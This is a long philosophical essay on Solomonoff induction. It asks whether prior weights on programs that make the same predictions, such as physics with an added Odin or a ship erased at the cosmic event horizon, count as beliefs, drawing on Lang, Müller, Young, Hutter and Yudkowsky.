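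The spring fits this well. The formula $p=m\dot q$ translates Hamilton's description into Lagrange's and back without loss. The two programs therefore make the same claim about the world, and the eight-to-one ratio between them only compares notations. But translating the Odin program into plain physics deletes Odin, and we couldn't recover him from the result. The Odin program therefore makes a second claim, which can have its own probability.

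I think this is the right way to divide the two examples, but the division does not come from universal induction. Suppose a programmer writes a function called "Odin" that only calls the physics function. One commenter would accept this as the same theory, since this Odin is closer to a programming mistake than to a god. You can't tell from the program text whether a block of code represents a thing or only organizes the calculation. Someone has to decide that before the within-class weights can count as beliefs about anything.

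### Any set of weights belongs to some machine

Even after that decision, the weights have to come from somewhere, and it turns out that they can be almost anything. The reason lies in the proof by Wood and colleagues that Solomonoff's construction and the universal mixture yield the same priors, apart from the value for the empty string. (Researchers had known since 1970 that the two agree up to constant factors.)

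To get from a machine to a mixture, recall that every program that produces output on $U$ begins with a code $I(i)$ for some machine $T_i$. We can sort the sum for $M(x)$ by that code:

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\,\lambda_i(x)$$

where $\lambda_i(x)$ is the probability that $T_i$, fed with coin flips, prints a string beginning with $x$. The $\lambda_i$ include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The weights $2^{-|I(i)|}$ are positive, and by Kraft's inequality they add up to at most one. So $M$ is a universal mixture.

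The other direction starts with a mixture $\sum_i w_i\nu_i$ and builds a machine for it. A computer approximates each weight $w_i$ from below and writes it as a sum of powers of one half. For each term $2^{-k}$ it reserves a codeword of $k$ bits. The weights add up to at most one, so all the codewords fit in a prefix-free code. The new machine reads a codeword, looks up which $T_i$ it belongs to, and runs $T_i$ on the rest of the input. For example, if two hypotheses have weights 5/8 and 3/8, the first could have the codewords 0 and 100 and the second 11 and 101. Random input then selects the first with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac18=\tfrac58$ and the second with probability $\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac38$.

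The empty string is an exception because every machine starts with an empty output, so $M$ has the value one there, while a mixture also contains semimeasures with smaller values. Wood and colleagues also found that a third definition, which requires only that a semimeasure dominate all the others, is broader. $M$ meets it, but so do some semimeasures that aren't universal mixtures. One of these is certain to produce a first bit, so it can't give weight to the hypothesis that nothing ever appears. Dominance is enough to prove convergence, so good predictions don't require a prior that gives weight to every hypothesis.

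The second half of the proof matters most for Odin. We can choose any positive weights that a computer can approximate from below and that sum to at most one, and some universal machine will have those weights built into its codes. Many machines on the list compute the same semimeasure, and we can divide the weight among them as we like.

### What the data leave alone

We can see how complete this freedom is by swapping two codes on the five-program machine, so that A is 0100 and B is 00. Every value of $m$ stays the same, because $m$ contains only the sum of the two weights, but the odds change from four to one in favour of A to four to one in favour of B. Unlike doubling the codes in the earlier example, which changed the predictions for a while, this swap never changes any prediction.

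The same swap works on a universal machine. In the construction by Wood and colleagues, we can exchange the codewords of two machines that compute the same semimeasure without changing the mixture. So someone who knew every value of $M$ still couldn't work out how the codes divide the weight between physics with Odin and physics without him.

More data corrects the predictions of a poorly chosen machine. Suppose a machine initially gives a wrong hypothesis 1,000 times the weight of the true one. If the true hypothesis predicts the next ten bits with certainty and the wrong one gives each bit an even chance, those bits shift the odds by a factor of 1,024 and put the true hypothesis ahead. But data never changes the odds between two equivalent programs, because both make the same predictions, so a machine that starts with odds of a million to one for or against Odin keeps them.

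In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang compares his class weights with a more common prior, which numbers the hypotheses on a computable list and gives hypothesis $i$ the weight $2^{-K(i)}$. Under this prior, a change of machine alters each weight by at most a constant factor, which isn't true of class weights. Lang counts this as a real advantage, and it is one for proving theorems about infinitely many hypotheses. But it doesn't help much in comparing just two, Lagrange's and Hamilton's. If the translator between two machines has 300 bits, either weight could change by a factor of up to $2^{300}$, so the bound is too loose to settle a ratio of eight to one.

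### Equal predictions from unequal priors

cousin_it suggested avoiding this by assigning probabilities only to whole equivalence classes. That removes the split between A and B, but the predictions still don't determine the weights of the classes. Lang's example of a source that flips a coin at the start, from the discussion under his post, shows why.

Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be two machines that compute the semimeasures $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$. A third machine $T$ reads one input bit and then behaves like $T_0$ if the bit is 0 and like $T_1$ if it is 1. With random input, it computes

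$$\nu=\tfrac12\nu_0+\tfrac12\nu_1$$

These are three different hypotheses, and no two of them are observationally equivalent if $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ differ. Suppose $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ both produce independent bits, which are 1 with probability 1/4 under $\nu_0$ and 3/4 under $\nu_1$. One prior puts all its weight on $\nu$, another puts 1/2 on each of the components $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$, and the last puts 1/3 on each of the three hypotheses. The table shows the posterior weights under each prior after the observations 111.

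| Prior | Weight of $\nu$ | Weight of $\nu_0$ | Weight of $\nu_1$ | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on $\nu$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.732 |
| Half on each component | 0 | 1/28 | 27/28 | 0.732 |
| A third on each | 1/3 | 1/42 | 9/14 | 0.732 |

The entries in the last column will agree for any observations, because all three priors give every string $x$ the probability $\nu(x)$. For the same reason, the weight of $\nu$ never changes in the first and third rows. Bayes' rule multiplies it by $\nu(x)$ and divides by the probability of $x$ under the prior, which is also $\nu(x)$. Someone who starts with a probability of one third that the world flipped a coin will still have that probability after a million bits.

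The prior in the top row can still update, because $\nu$ shifts weight between its components. Lang first described this prior as unable to update, and a reader pointed out the mistake. After 111, the probability within $\nu$ that source 1 was chosen is 27/28, the same as under the second prior. In the third row, the share for source 1 inside $\nu$ and the separate weight of $\nu_1$ also add up to 27/28. All three priors therefore give the same probabilities for which source is producing the bits, and differ only on whether a coin flip selected it.

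The reader thought that our only real choice was $M$ and that dividing it into hypotheses was notation, so if the induction went badly, $M$ was a bad prior however we had written it down. Lang answered that the division affects the error bound one can prove, and that he finds some priors more natural than others. The first point is true, but it supports the reader, because the bound differs across the three rows while the actual errors are the same. If $\nu_1$ is the true source, its prior weight of 1/2 in the second row gives an error bound of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and its weight of 1/3 in the third row gives $\ln 3$, or 1.10. In the top row its weight is zero, and this method gives no bound.

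Lang notes that the full mixture $M$ is in this situation throughout. The hypotheses it averages include the priors of other universal machines, and each of those priors is itself a mixture of all the hypotheses. One can move weight from such a prior to its components without changing $M$ anywhere. Wyeth's numbering would fix one division of the weight by choosing one machine, but other divisions would still give exactly the same predictions.

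### Averaging over the machines

If the choice of machine is arbitrary, why not average over all of them? Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, examined what happens when a prior of priors, or hyperprior, gives each universal machine $U_i$ a weight $\mathcal H(U_i)$:

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x)$$

The priors obtained by averaging over machines are exactly the Solomonoff priors. Averaging therefore amounts to choosing another machine, and one has to justify the hyperprior instead of the choice of machine.

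Half of this is easy to see. The average gives positive weight to at least one universal mixture, which in turn gives positive weight to every hypothesis, so the average is a universal mixture as well. For the other half, Young starts with any universal mixture $\xi$ and any average $c$. Since $\xi$ contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure, it contains $c$ with some positive weight. Take away a smaller amount $\delta$ of $c$ and rescale what remains. The result $\xi'$ is still a universal mixture, and

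$$\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi'+\delta\,c$$

The right-hand side is an average of the required kind, because $\xi'$ is on the list of universal mixtures and $c$ is already an average over that list. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. Young also shows that adding non-universal machines to the list doesn't change the set of priors.

All this concerns a single sequence. Young introduced the hyperprior to model learning from a dataset of many separate sequences, as in the training of language models. There, the division into hypotheses does affect predictions. Suppose the first sequence is 111 and a second one begins. If every sequence comes from $\nu$, the coin is flipped again at the start, so the first new bit is 1 with probability 1/2. If one of the two sources produces all the sequences and we don't know which, the probability is 0.732. "The world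 flips a coin" and "we don't know which world this is" now lead to different predictions, and we can tell which is right given enough sequences. Young proves that, however large the dataset, the total excess error in bits is at most $-\log_2$ of the weight that the hyperprior gives to the true source, which is one bit in this example.

This partly supports Lang's intuition that the two priors mean different things. But an observer whose life is a single sequence can't test the difference, because the universe doesn't start again. No number of repetitions changes the odds between physics with Odin and physics without him, because both assign the same probability to every sequence in every dataset. One limitation Young lists is that the theory considers programs separately and only by their outputs. A practical approximation might recognize programs with identical predictions and combine them.

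### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller accepts that only the predictions are real and builds a theory on that basis. In *Law without law* (2020), he begins with an observer's state, which comprises all the information in the observer at one moment, including memories and present observations. A finite string of bits $x$ encodes it. The next state is $x0$ or $x1$, and the probability that the new bit is $a$ is

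$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

The division makes the two probabilities add up to one, which they needn't do under $M$ itself. Müller treats $P$ as an objective chance. He says that an insect about to walk off a table is likely to experience falling next, even if it can't hold any belief about it.

These postulates mention neither an external world nor a computer. Müller uses the equality theorem to defend leaving out the computer. Universal mixtures lead to the same priors as Turing machines but require only the general notion of computability, so the priors can be defined without starting from Turing machines, a choice that may seem arbitrary. He uses the machines as mathematical tools and does not claim that one is running anywhere.

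The appearance of an external world follows from the same theorem. Because $M$ is a mixture, drawing bits from it gives the same results as first choosing a probabilistic law, with probability equal to its weight, and then drawing the bits from that law. In the long run, an observer's experiences will therefore tend to look like the typical output of one law, and laws with short programs are the most likely. The experiences can still be very complicated, since a law as simple as "toss a fair coin" has outcomes that no short program can reproduce. While ordinary physics assumes an external world with simple laws, Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) uses this result to explain why people seem to find themselves in one.

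Müller counts as predictions only those statements that are the same for every universal machine. The odds between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations depend on the machine, as do the odds between physics with Odin and physics without him, so neither ratio is part of the theory. *Algorithmic Idealism* applies the same idea to observers, proposing that an agent should think of itself as the equivalence class of all the places where its state occurs, with no further fact about which of them it is in.

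The restriction also leaves out much that one would like to know. Müller concedes that a suitable choice of machine can make the probability of the next bit almost any number between zero and one. He replies that we must keep the machine fixed once we have chosen it, so we can't keep adjusting it to get the numbers we like, and that different machines will agree on many long-run statistics. This is a reasonable defence of the long-run predictions, but it leaves no definite probability for the next observation, although that question was supposed to be basic to the theory. States in this model also only grow, so an observer never loses information about the past. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a version without it. He also accepts that different observers don't always share one world, since each observer's chances depend only on that observer's state.

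### Programs as descriptions

A more basic objection is that a program is only a way to predict observations, so we can't infer anything about what exists from its length. A physicist's simulation of the spring has loops and memory addresses and rounds its numbers, but nobody thinks these are features of the spring. Whether the simulation stores momentum or velocity is also a fact only about the simulation. If so, the record of Odin in a program's memory should be a fact only about that program. On this view, the weight of a million to one measures only how much longer one program is than another.

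Lang leans the same way, although his derivation assumes that a random program generated our world. He regards the universal distribution as probably just a useful model, because it depends on a machine that feels unnatural to him and he isn't sure that the universe is discrete or computed at all. He suggests that we may live in a continuous mathematical structure. Müller's theory can accommodate many continuous structures, because it requires only that an algorithm can compute the probabilities of experimental outcomes, and their finite definitions make this possible. This supports using programs to make predictions, but it doesn't show that anything inside a successful program corresponds to something in the world, and Müller doesn't claim that it does.

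A defender of the low probability for Odin can reply that scientists often infer what exists from the structure of their best theories. In the spring example, we infer positions and forces from the equations but ignore the choice between $p$ and $\dot q$, because every formulation includes positions and forces in some form, while the choice of variable differs between formulations. Odin fails this test because we can delete him from the program and still have a complete theory of the spring. This argument is about what a theory needs and doesn't depend on any particular ratio of weights. To turn it into a probability, we would have to say how unlikely an unneeded thing is, and universal induction gives only a number that depends on the machine.

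## A spaceship that crosses the cosmological horizon

Taking Odin out of a program makes it shorter and leaves the physics complete. Some other hidden things follow from the laws of physics, so a program needs extra code to remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave two examples in 2008. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, someone sends a photon towards one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. In *Decoherence is Simple*, a spaceship leaves Earth at nine tenths of the speed of light. After some point, nothing the ship does can ever reach us. Should we believe that the ship stops existing at that point?

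That moment comes only if the expansion of the universe accelerates, as current cosmology holds. The event horizon is then the farthest distance that light leaving now can ever reach. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. We see them by light that left them long ago and will never see them as they are today.

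Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gives a simple way to work out where a ship crosses. Light that leaves now can cover at most 16.6 billion light-years, measured on a grid that expands with the universe. A ship that travels a distance $R$ at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light uses up $R/v$ of this budget, and a signal back to Earth uses another $R$. The last place from which the ship can signal home therefore satisfies

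$$\frac{R}{v}+R=16.6 \quad\text{so that}\quad R=\frac{16.6\,v}{1+v}$$

For $v=0.9$ that is about 7.9 billion light-years. Olson compares settling the region beyond it to settling the inside of a black hole. Light that the ship sent earlier keeps reaching Earth, growing redder over time, so nobody on Earth sees the ship cross the horizon.

### Two programs for one launch

Suppose a program called Keep applies the laws of physics everywhere and prints what an observer on Earth sees. A second program, Delete, is the same except for an added rule that erases whatever crosses that observer's event horizon. If the rule takes 40 bits, Delete has $2^{-40}$ times the weight of Keep, or about one part in 1.1 trillion. No observation can change this ratio, because both programs print the same bits forever.

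The figure of 40 bits is only an illustration, but the rule has real work to do. At time $t$ the horizon lies at a grid distance of

$$\int_t^{\infty}\frac{c\,dt'}{a(t')}$$

where $a$ is the scale of the universe and $c$ the speed of light, so the rule needs a formula for the whole future expansion. It must also spare the light already on its way to Earth. And it has to use the right boundary. One of Yudkowsky's readers took this to be the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, but astronomers can see galaxies beyond that distance. A program that erased them there would make false predictions.

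The two programs predict the same observations only if nothing leaks back across the horizon. Another reader suggested that a scrambled trace of the ship might eventually return as radiation, as physicists expect for things that fall into black holes. *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* quotes a bolder claim by the physicist Leonard Susskind, that the radiation filling our part of space contains the details of regions beyond the horizon. If something like this is true of the ship, erasing it would change an observation somewhere, and Keep and Delete would be ordinary competing hypotheses that data could distinguish. Yudkowsky's case leaves out this possibility.

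### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky first points out that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. A reader replied that this law is a generalization from the cases people have examined, so it can't rule out an exception that nobody could examine. That is correct, but the theory would need an extra law to include the exception, and extra laws make a theory less probable.

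Yudkowsky then argues that we assign probability to a set of equations, which a great deal of evidence supports. The equations logically imply that the photon continues to exist, so this claim needs no probability of its own. For that reason, he thinks it isn't quite right to say that the photon continues because it is simpler for it to continue. He calls this kind of belief belief in the implied invisible. Someone who thinks that the Flying Spaghetti Monster ate the photon, or who believes without any reason that it hit a speck of dust, believes in an additional invisible, which is a separate claim with its own probability penalty. Yudkowsky advises holding no beliefs about invisible things beyond what tested laws imply.

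Many scientists reason in a similar way. *Multiverse cosmological models* says it is almost universally accepted that a theory may predict unobservable entities if it also has testable consequences. For example, *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) says that the successful predictions of cosmological inflation, a theory of the very early universe, have led some scientists to take its parallel universes more seriously.

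But what is implied depends on which laws we believe. The laws in Delete imply that the ship vanishes, just as the laws in Keep imply that it continues, and any experiment that supports one set supports the other equally. Only the 40 bits favour Keep. Universal induction therefore works more like the explanation Yudkowsky rejected, that continuing is simpler, than like the one he replaced it with. His version does have the advantage of making us judge the simplicity of whole theories. Otherwise someone could consider invisible things one at a time and believe in whichever sounded simple.

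Tested laws also leave many outcomes uncertain. For example, we can't use them to determine from what we know whether the photon hits a speck of dust, but they give a small chance that it will. That chance is part of the implied invisible, and only confidence in a collision beyond that chance is additional.

### Why a large world need not be improbable

William of Ockham's original rule warns against multiplying entities beyond necessity. If entities are objects, the rule favors Delete, because under Delete the ship's quarks and electrons no longer exist after the crossing. But in universal induction, only longer code lowers a program's weight. Once a program describes one galaxy, adding a billion more that obey the same laws takes more memory but hardly any more code. "Extra quarks are free," as Yudkowsky puts it. He also gives the example of a gram of hydrogen, which contains six hundred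 billion trillion atoms. Physicists needed only a moderate amount of evidence to accept that number, but no feasible amount would support a theory with that many separately specified laws.

Yudkowsky argues that using more memory should not lower a program's prior weight. Each bit of a program can be either 0 or 1, so the available probability has to be divided between the two, while using more memory doesn't exclude any alternative. This explains why a prior need not penalize memory use, but it doesn't show that a penalty would be wrong. We could multiply the weight of every program by a positive factor that shrinks with its memory use and still have a prior.

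One reader thought that a very small penalty might be justified, based on $\log^*$ of the memory. This is the number of times one has to take a logarithm before the result is at most one. For $10^{120}$ bits and base-2 logarithms, it is 5 with or without the spaceship, so the ratio between Delete and Keep remains $2^{-40}$.

A larger penalty for memory can reverse the result. Suppose we count the memory in use after the crossing and make a program's weight inversely proportional to it. Delete then matches Keep's weight only if what has crossed the horizon needs about $2^{40}$ times as much memory as everything still within it, and no ship needs that much. If each bit of memory instead halves the weight, Delete outweighs Keep once the ship takes more than 40 bits to store. Believing that the ship still exists therefore requires little or no penalty for memory.

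Objects do add bits to a hypothesis when a prediction depends on their exact states. A reader objected that if you send a friend a program that simulates quarks but leave out their positions, the friend can't reproduce your predictions, so the positions are part of the code, just as the laws are. Yudkowsky had already made an exception for this case, and *Decoherence is Simple* states more carefully that a theory is penalized for the things it has to mention explicitly, because it can't sum over their possible states. For example, if the theories are meant to explain an amazing billiards shot, one with ten specific collisions between ten specific balls is penalized more than one with five.

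A thermometer reading illustrates the effect of summing probabilities. Suppose that the air in a room can have $2^{1010}$ arrangements at 22 °C but only $2^{1000}$ at 20 °C, and that we consider the two temperatures equally likely. (The real numbers are far larger.) Each arrangement at 22 °C is then 1,024 times less probable than each one at 20 °C, but there are 1,024 times as many of them. These effects cancel, so the low probability of each arrangement is no reason to distrust a thermometer that shows 22 °C.

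The same holds for the ship. Both programs have to reproduce what people on Earth saw of it before the crossing, and they need the same number of bits to do so. After the crossing, Keep can let chance determine what happens to the crew. Leaving these details open doesn't lower the program's weight, just as leaving the content of dead code open doesn't.

That also bears on a question raised in the discussion of *The Strong Occam's Razor*, whether a region outside our past light cone is as likely to contain unicorns as galaxies. The user cousin_it at first felt free to withhold judgment because the answer would never matter to anyone here, but on reflection chose galaxies because simpler programs have more weight. Galaxies come from the same laws and kind of starting conditions as our own surroundings, whereas a region full of unicorns needs its own description.

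### From a program to a world

A reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* asked how Yudkowsky's final position differed from the one he had rejected. Another reader answered that universal induction has no term for photons. It assigns weights to programs that print observations, and we then use the laws we find in those programs to talk about photons. The weights alone don't justify this second step, which is also harder than it seems.

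Delete is one of many programs that change the ship's fate. Others erase the ship a year after the crossing, turn it into gold or make a second copy. Suppose there is one such rule of 40 bits, two of 41 bits, four of 42 bits, and so on up to 139 bits. Each length contributes $2^{-40}$ of Keep's weight, so all 100 lengths together contribute about one part in 11 billion. The chance of some strange fate is then a hundred times the chance of vanishing exactly at the horizon. As with dead code, the total is limited. If every exception begins with the same ten-bit marker, the total can't exceed $2^{-10}$ of Keep's weight, which is a much weaker guarantee than one in a trillion.

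A program can also leave out the ship without any rule for deleting it. Imagine a simplified world in which space is a row of cells, and a law $f$ determines the next state of each cell from its present state and those of its two neighbours. One program stores the whole row, updates every cell and prints the state of the observer's cell. Another treats the law as a recursive function:

$$s(i,t)=f\big(s(i-1,t-1),\,s(i,t-1),\,s(i+1,t-1)\big)$$

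The program computes the state of the observer's cell by working backwards through everything that could have influenced it, down to the initial states, and it computes nothing else. In an expanding space, the same method would never compute a ship beyond the horizon, even though the code contains no exception or formula for the horizon.

Which of the two programs is shorter depends on the machine. Built-in recursion shortens the recursive program, and built-in commands for updating long lists shorten the one that stores the whole row. If the law involves chance, the recursive program needs extra code so that a cell has the same state each time the calculation returns to it. If space is infinite, no program can finish updating the whole row even once, so the program that stores the row needs extra code to decide what to compute.

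Whether someone who trusts the recursive program should believe the ship still exists depends on what they think the world consists of. If it consists of whatever the program computes, the ship is gone, and its disappearance didn't add 40 bits to the program. If it consists of whatever the law describes, the ship continues, because $f$ applies to every cell. Yudkowsky's argument requires the second reading, which is natural because physicists regard the equations as the content of a theory and the order of calculation as a convenience. But it is an assumption about how to interpret programs, and it is separate from the dispute about whether weights within a class are beliefs at all.

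### A universe that kept growing

Yudkowsky also defends free memory by appealing to history. People once put the Earth at the centre of a small universe. Then the Milky Way turned out to consist of stars and many of the nebulae turned out to be galaxies, while ordinary matter turned out to contain enormous numbers of atoms. A version of Occam's razor that favoured the smaller universe would have been wrong each time. (Yudkowsky remembered reading that people had used the razor against the existence of other galaxies, but admitted that he couldn't find a source.)

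This is good evidence about predictions, because the larger worlds led people to expect observations that the smaller ones didn't, and people later made those observations. But it is weak evidence about the ship, because the record includes only things that people eventually detected. Someone who didn't penalize hypotheses for the size of their worlds, but believed that everything vanishes at the event horizon, would have done just as well in every one of these cases. We also can't argue that the razor will work here because it has worked so far. As Yudkowsky notes in *A Priori*, inferring the razor's future success from its past success already uses the razor.

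The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology*, argues in small steps from galaxies too faint for present telescopes, whose existence everyone accepts, to separate universes from other big bangs. His second step is galaxies whose light hasn't had time to reach us. If the expansion of the universe were slowing down, our remote descendants would see them, and Rees thinks a wait of billions of years makes no difference in principle. Because the expansion is accelerating, some galaxies will never come into view, but he finds it hard to see why that should matter if we can't see them now in either case. In an earlier version, *Concluding Perspective*, he concedes that some may call the argument a slippery slope.

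Universal induction treats a very long wait differently from an endless one. A program that erases a galaxy due to appear in a trillion years makes a different prediction from one that keeps it, so the two are in different classes and data will eventually distinguish them. If the galaxy will never appear, they are in the same class and no data can distinguish them. But the prior odds are the same in both cases if the erasing rule has the same length, so our reason for believing in the galaxy today is also the same, which supports Rees on this step.

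*Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* accepts that we can reasonably assume there are galaxies beyond the visual horizon, but argues that we can't infer the nature of disconnected universes, because neither continuity nor a causal connection links them to what we see. The ship does have a causal connection to what we see. In *Multiverses and Cosmology*, Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner define the universe as a single connected spacetime, in which causal chains may run forwards and backwards in time, and note that it extends past event horizons. Yudkowsky traces such a chain in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), from our observation of the shipyard back to the shipyard and then forward to the ship. The chain explains how we can refer to a ship we can't detect, but it doesn't favour Keep over Delete, since both programs include the shipyard and the launch.

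### Whether the question is empty

Some readers think there is nothing here to be right or wrong about. One argued under the 2008 essay that existence is a relation between things, so the photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer affect him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant. *this territory does not exist*, a 2020 LessWrong post, defends the stricter view that "the photon exists" means nothing beyond the predictions of a model that contains a photon. Its author agrees that it would be silly to claim the photon disappears. The author finds Yudkowsky's appeal to Solomonoff induction ironic, because the theory predicts by averaging over many machines that contain different entities. Taking all those entities literally would mean believing in far more than almost anyone does.

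That is a fair objection to inferring what the world contains from a single program. But it doesn't show that the question about the ship is meaningless, since someone can be uncertain which of several programs describes the world. A follow-up post, *The Short Case for Verificationism*, tries to close this gap by arguing that we can't rule out that every mathematically possible world exists and that we are in many of them at once, in which case claims about what "our" world contains have no meaning. Even then, we could meaningfully ask what share of those worlds, by weight, still contain the ship, though the answer would depend on the machine.

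The stricter view also affects statements about much more than distant ships. One critic imagined rolling a six and then erasing every memory of it. The statement that the die showed a six can no longer be checked, but it would be odd if erasing the memory had also made the statement meaningless. *The Fabric of Real Things* gives a similar example, the claim that the particles at the centre of the Sun did not briefly form a chocolate cake on a certain day in 2003. No one will ever test this claim, yet it seems plainly true.

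Keep and Delete are equivalent only for observations made on Earth. If the crew survive the crossing, their observations contradict Delete, and from their position it is the Earth that has crossed a horizon. One reader asked whether a passenger should worry about the Earth ceasing to exist during the journey. Another, in the later debate about Odin, proposed calling two theories equivalent only if they yield the same observations for every possible observer, which would make Keep and Delete different theories.

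A defender of the stricter view can answer that counting the crew's observations assumes what is in dispute. *this territory does not exist* accepts that the same doubt applies to the people around us, and says that whether other people have inner experiences is an equally incoherent question. Yudkowsky had asked whether it would be worth sending a colony ship to benefit the people who will live out there. It replies that helping such people is no harder to justify than helping a neighbour, though on this view both are hard to justify.

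## An observer in a world with distant copies

Keep and Delete both print what someone on Earth sees, so each program needs instructions for finding Earth in the world it computes, and those instructions take up bits. Yudkowsky's rule that extra objects add no bits covers the laws of a world but not these instructions. A larger world may need no more laws, but it has more places where the observer could be, so the instructions may be longer.

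Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides the program accordingly. One part, $q$, computes the world from its laws and initial conditions. The other part, $s$, extracts one observer's observations from that world, so it contains the location code and a description of what the observer can perceive. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length

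$$|q|+|s|$$

If we didn't count $|s|$, we would favor a worthless theory. A very short program can print the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite string, including a digital film of the entire history of our universe. But we can't use it to predict anything unless we know where in the string our universe is, and stating that position takes about as many bits as the film.

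Most locations take far fewer bits to specify. Hutter estimates that about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun from a list of stars in order of age. Another 3 bits specify the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits specify one person among seven billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program simulating the known laws of physics would take 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that on a universal machine, which is still 16,000 bits. When astronomers began to place humanity on an ordinary planet instead of at the centre of the universe, they added a few dozen bits to the location code and gained far better predictions.

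### Counting copies

Suppose a world has $2^{200}$ sites where a program could read off an observer's record, meaning all of the observer's observations so far as a string of bits. Each site can have its own 200-bit code, so a program that reads the record at one particular site has $2^{-200}$ times the weight of the laws alone.

If $2^{50}$ of the sites hold the same record, $2^{50}$ different programs print it, and their weights add up:

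$$2^{50}\times2^{-200}=2^{-150}$$

The record therefore costs 150 bits, although each copy of the observer still costs 200. The next table varies the size of the world.

| World | Sites | Copies | Bits for one copy | Bits for the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observer | $2^{200}$ | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Many copies | $2^{200}$ | $2^{50}$ | 200 | 150 |
| Larger, with the same density of copies | $2^{300}$ | $2^{150}$ | 300 | 150 |
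| Twice as large, new half empty | $2^{201}$ | $2^{50}$ | 201 | 151 |
| $2^{100}$ times as large, new part empty | $2^{300}$ | $2^{50}$ | 300 | 250 |

With codes of equal length, only the density of copies matters. Enlarging the world doesn't change a hypothesis's weight if the new regions contain copies at the same rate as the old ones, but each doubling of the world's size with empty space halves the weight, a penalty of one bit.

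In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physicists have narrowed the laws of nature down to two equally simple theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with the deciding experiment, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. But if one world contains a single copy of you and nothing else to choose from, while the other contains a trillion copies, picking out any one copy in the second world takes a code of about 40 bits. That makes each copy a trillion times less probable, which cancels the effect of having a trillion times as many. The philosopher would be right only if the second theory fitted a trillion times as many copies into the same number of sites.

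Hutter's rule selects the shortest pair and doesn't add up weights, but it still needs only about 150 bits for the record in the second row of the table, rather than the 200 needed to select a single copy. By the coding theorem, some single program must have about as much weight as all the copies together. Here that program could list the records that occur at least $2^{50}$ times, of which there are at most $2^{150}$, and pick one. This program prints the right record without selecting any one of the copies, so it doesn't specify where the observer is.

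The copies in the table have the same record up to now, but they aren't observationally equivalent if their future observations differ. Suppose three quarters of them will see a clear sky tomorrow and one quarter will see rain. The weight of $2^{-150}$ then divides in the same proportions, and universal induction gives rain a probability of 1/4. The record of an observer who sees rain takes 152 bits to specify. Tonight, an observer's uncertainty about which copy they are is partly ordinary uncertainty about the weather, and that part will end tomorrow morning.

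If the copies instead see the same things forever, each keeps a within-class weight of $2^{-50}$. Their surroundings can still differ in ways that never affect what they see. If a quarter of the copies have a large cluster of galaxies just beyond their horizon, an observer who treats these weights as beliefs will assign probability 1/4 to having such a cluster beyond their own.

### Shorter addresses for some places

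Universal induction doesn't require location codes of equal length, and in an infinite world they are impossible, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't have a finite sum. A location code can instead number the sites outwards from some natural origin, giving nearer sites shorter addresses.

If we add empty space to the world with $2^{200}$ sites, we can put a 0 in front of every old address and start every new address with a 1. Each old address is then 201 bits long, however large the new region is. Doubling the world's size a hundred times with empty space would add 100 bits to each old address if all sites were coded equally, but this code adds only one. A longer marker for the new region would reduce even that. If the new region gets only 1/1024 of the weight, the old region loses the equivalent of about 0.0014 bits.

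This avoids penalizing large worlds for empty space, but it also gives identical observers unequal weight. Suppose the new region is $2^{100}$ times as large as the old one and contains copies at the same density. The code with the one-bit marker gives half the weight to each region, so the record still takes 150 bits. But the $2^{50}$ copies in the old region get half the within-class weight, even though the new region contains $2^{100}$ times as many. Under equal coding, their share would be about $2^{-100}$.

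So an observer can make the same predictions under both codes but have very different beliefs about what lies beyond the horizon. If the old region is surrounded by galaxies and the new one is almost empty, the observer gives even odds that there are galaxies beyond the horizon under one code, and a probability close to zero under the other.

Leaving the rest of the world out of a program saves no bits, apart from a small difference in the instructions. If our region is one of $2^{50}$ similar ones, a program that computed only this region would have an address 50 bits shorter, but it would need 50 bits to state which region to compute. If our region is easy to describe, perhaps because it surrounds the origin, a program for the whole world can use the same description as the first part of its location code. Leaving out the rest may also add fewer bits than the length of an erasing rule suggests,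 since a program for the whole world has to contain part of the same information.

### Coordinates or a search

A location code can give coordinates in space and time, or it can describe a type of thing, search the world for examples and pick one from the list. Hutter's figure of 111 bits is for the second kind. It covers picking a star, a planet and a person from numbered lists, but leaves out the instructions for recognizing them.

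A program can instead locate the observer by coordinates, without describing what to look for. The observable universe contains about $10^{185}$ cubes one Planck length across (the smallest length that physicists usually consider), and it has existed for about $10^{61}$ of the corresponding units of time. Picking one cube at one moment takes about 820 bits, and a coarser grid takes fewer. Hutter's search is shorter than coordinates on the finest grid if a program can describe what to look for in fewer than about 700 bits.

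The size of the world affects the two methods differently. Suppose again that there are $2^{200}$ sites, and that $2^{80}$ of them contain an observer of some type, including $2^{50}$ copies of one particular record. Specifying the record by coordinates takes 150 bits. Specifying it by a search takes 30 bits plus the description of the type, because one in $2^{30}$ of the results is a match. If empty space makes the world $2^{40}$ times larger, coordinates of equal length take 190 bits, while the search takes the same number of bits as before. But a search through infinitely many observers needs an order, which gives shorter codes to observers early in the list.

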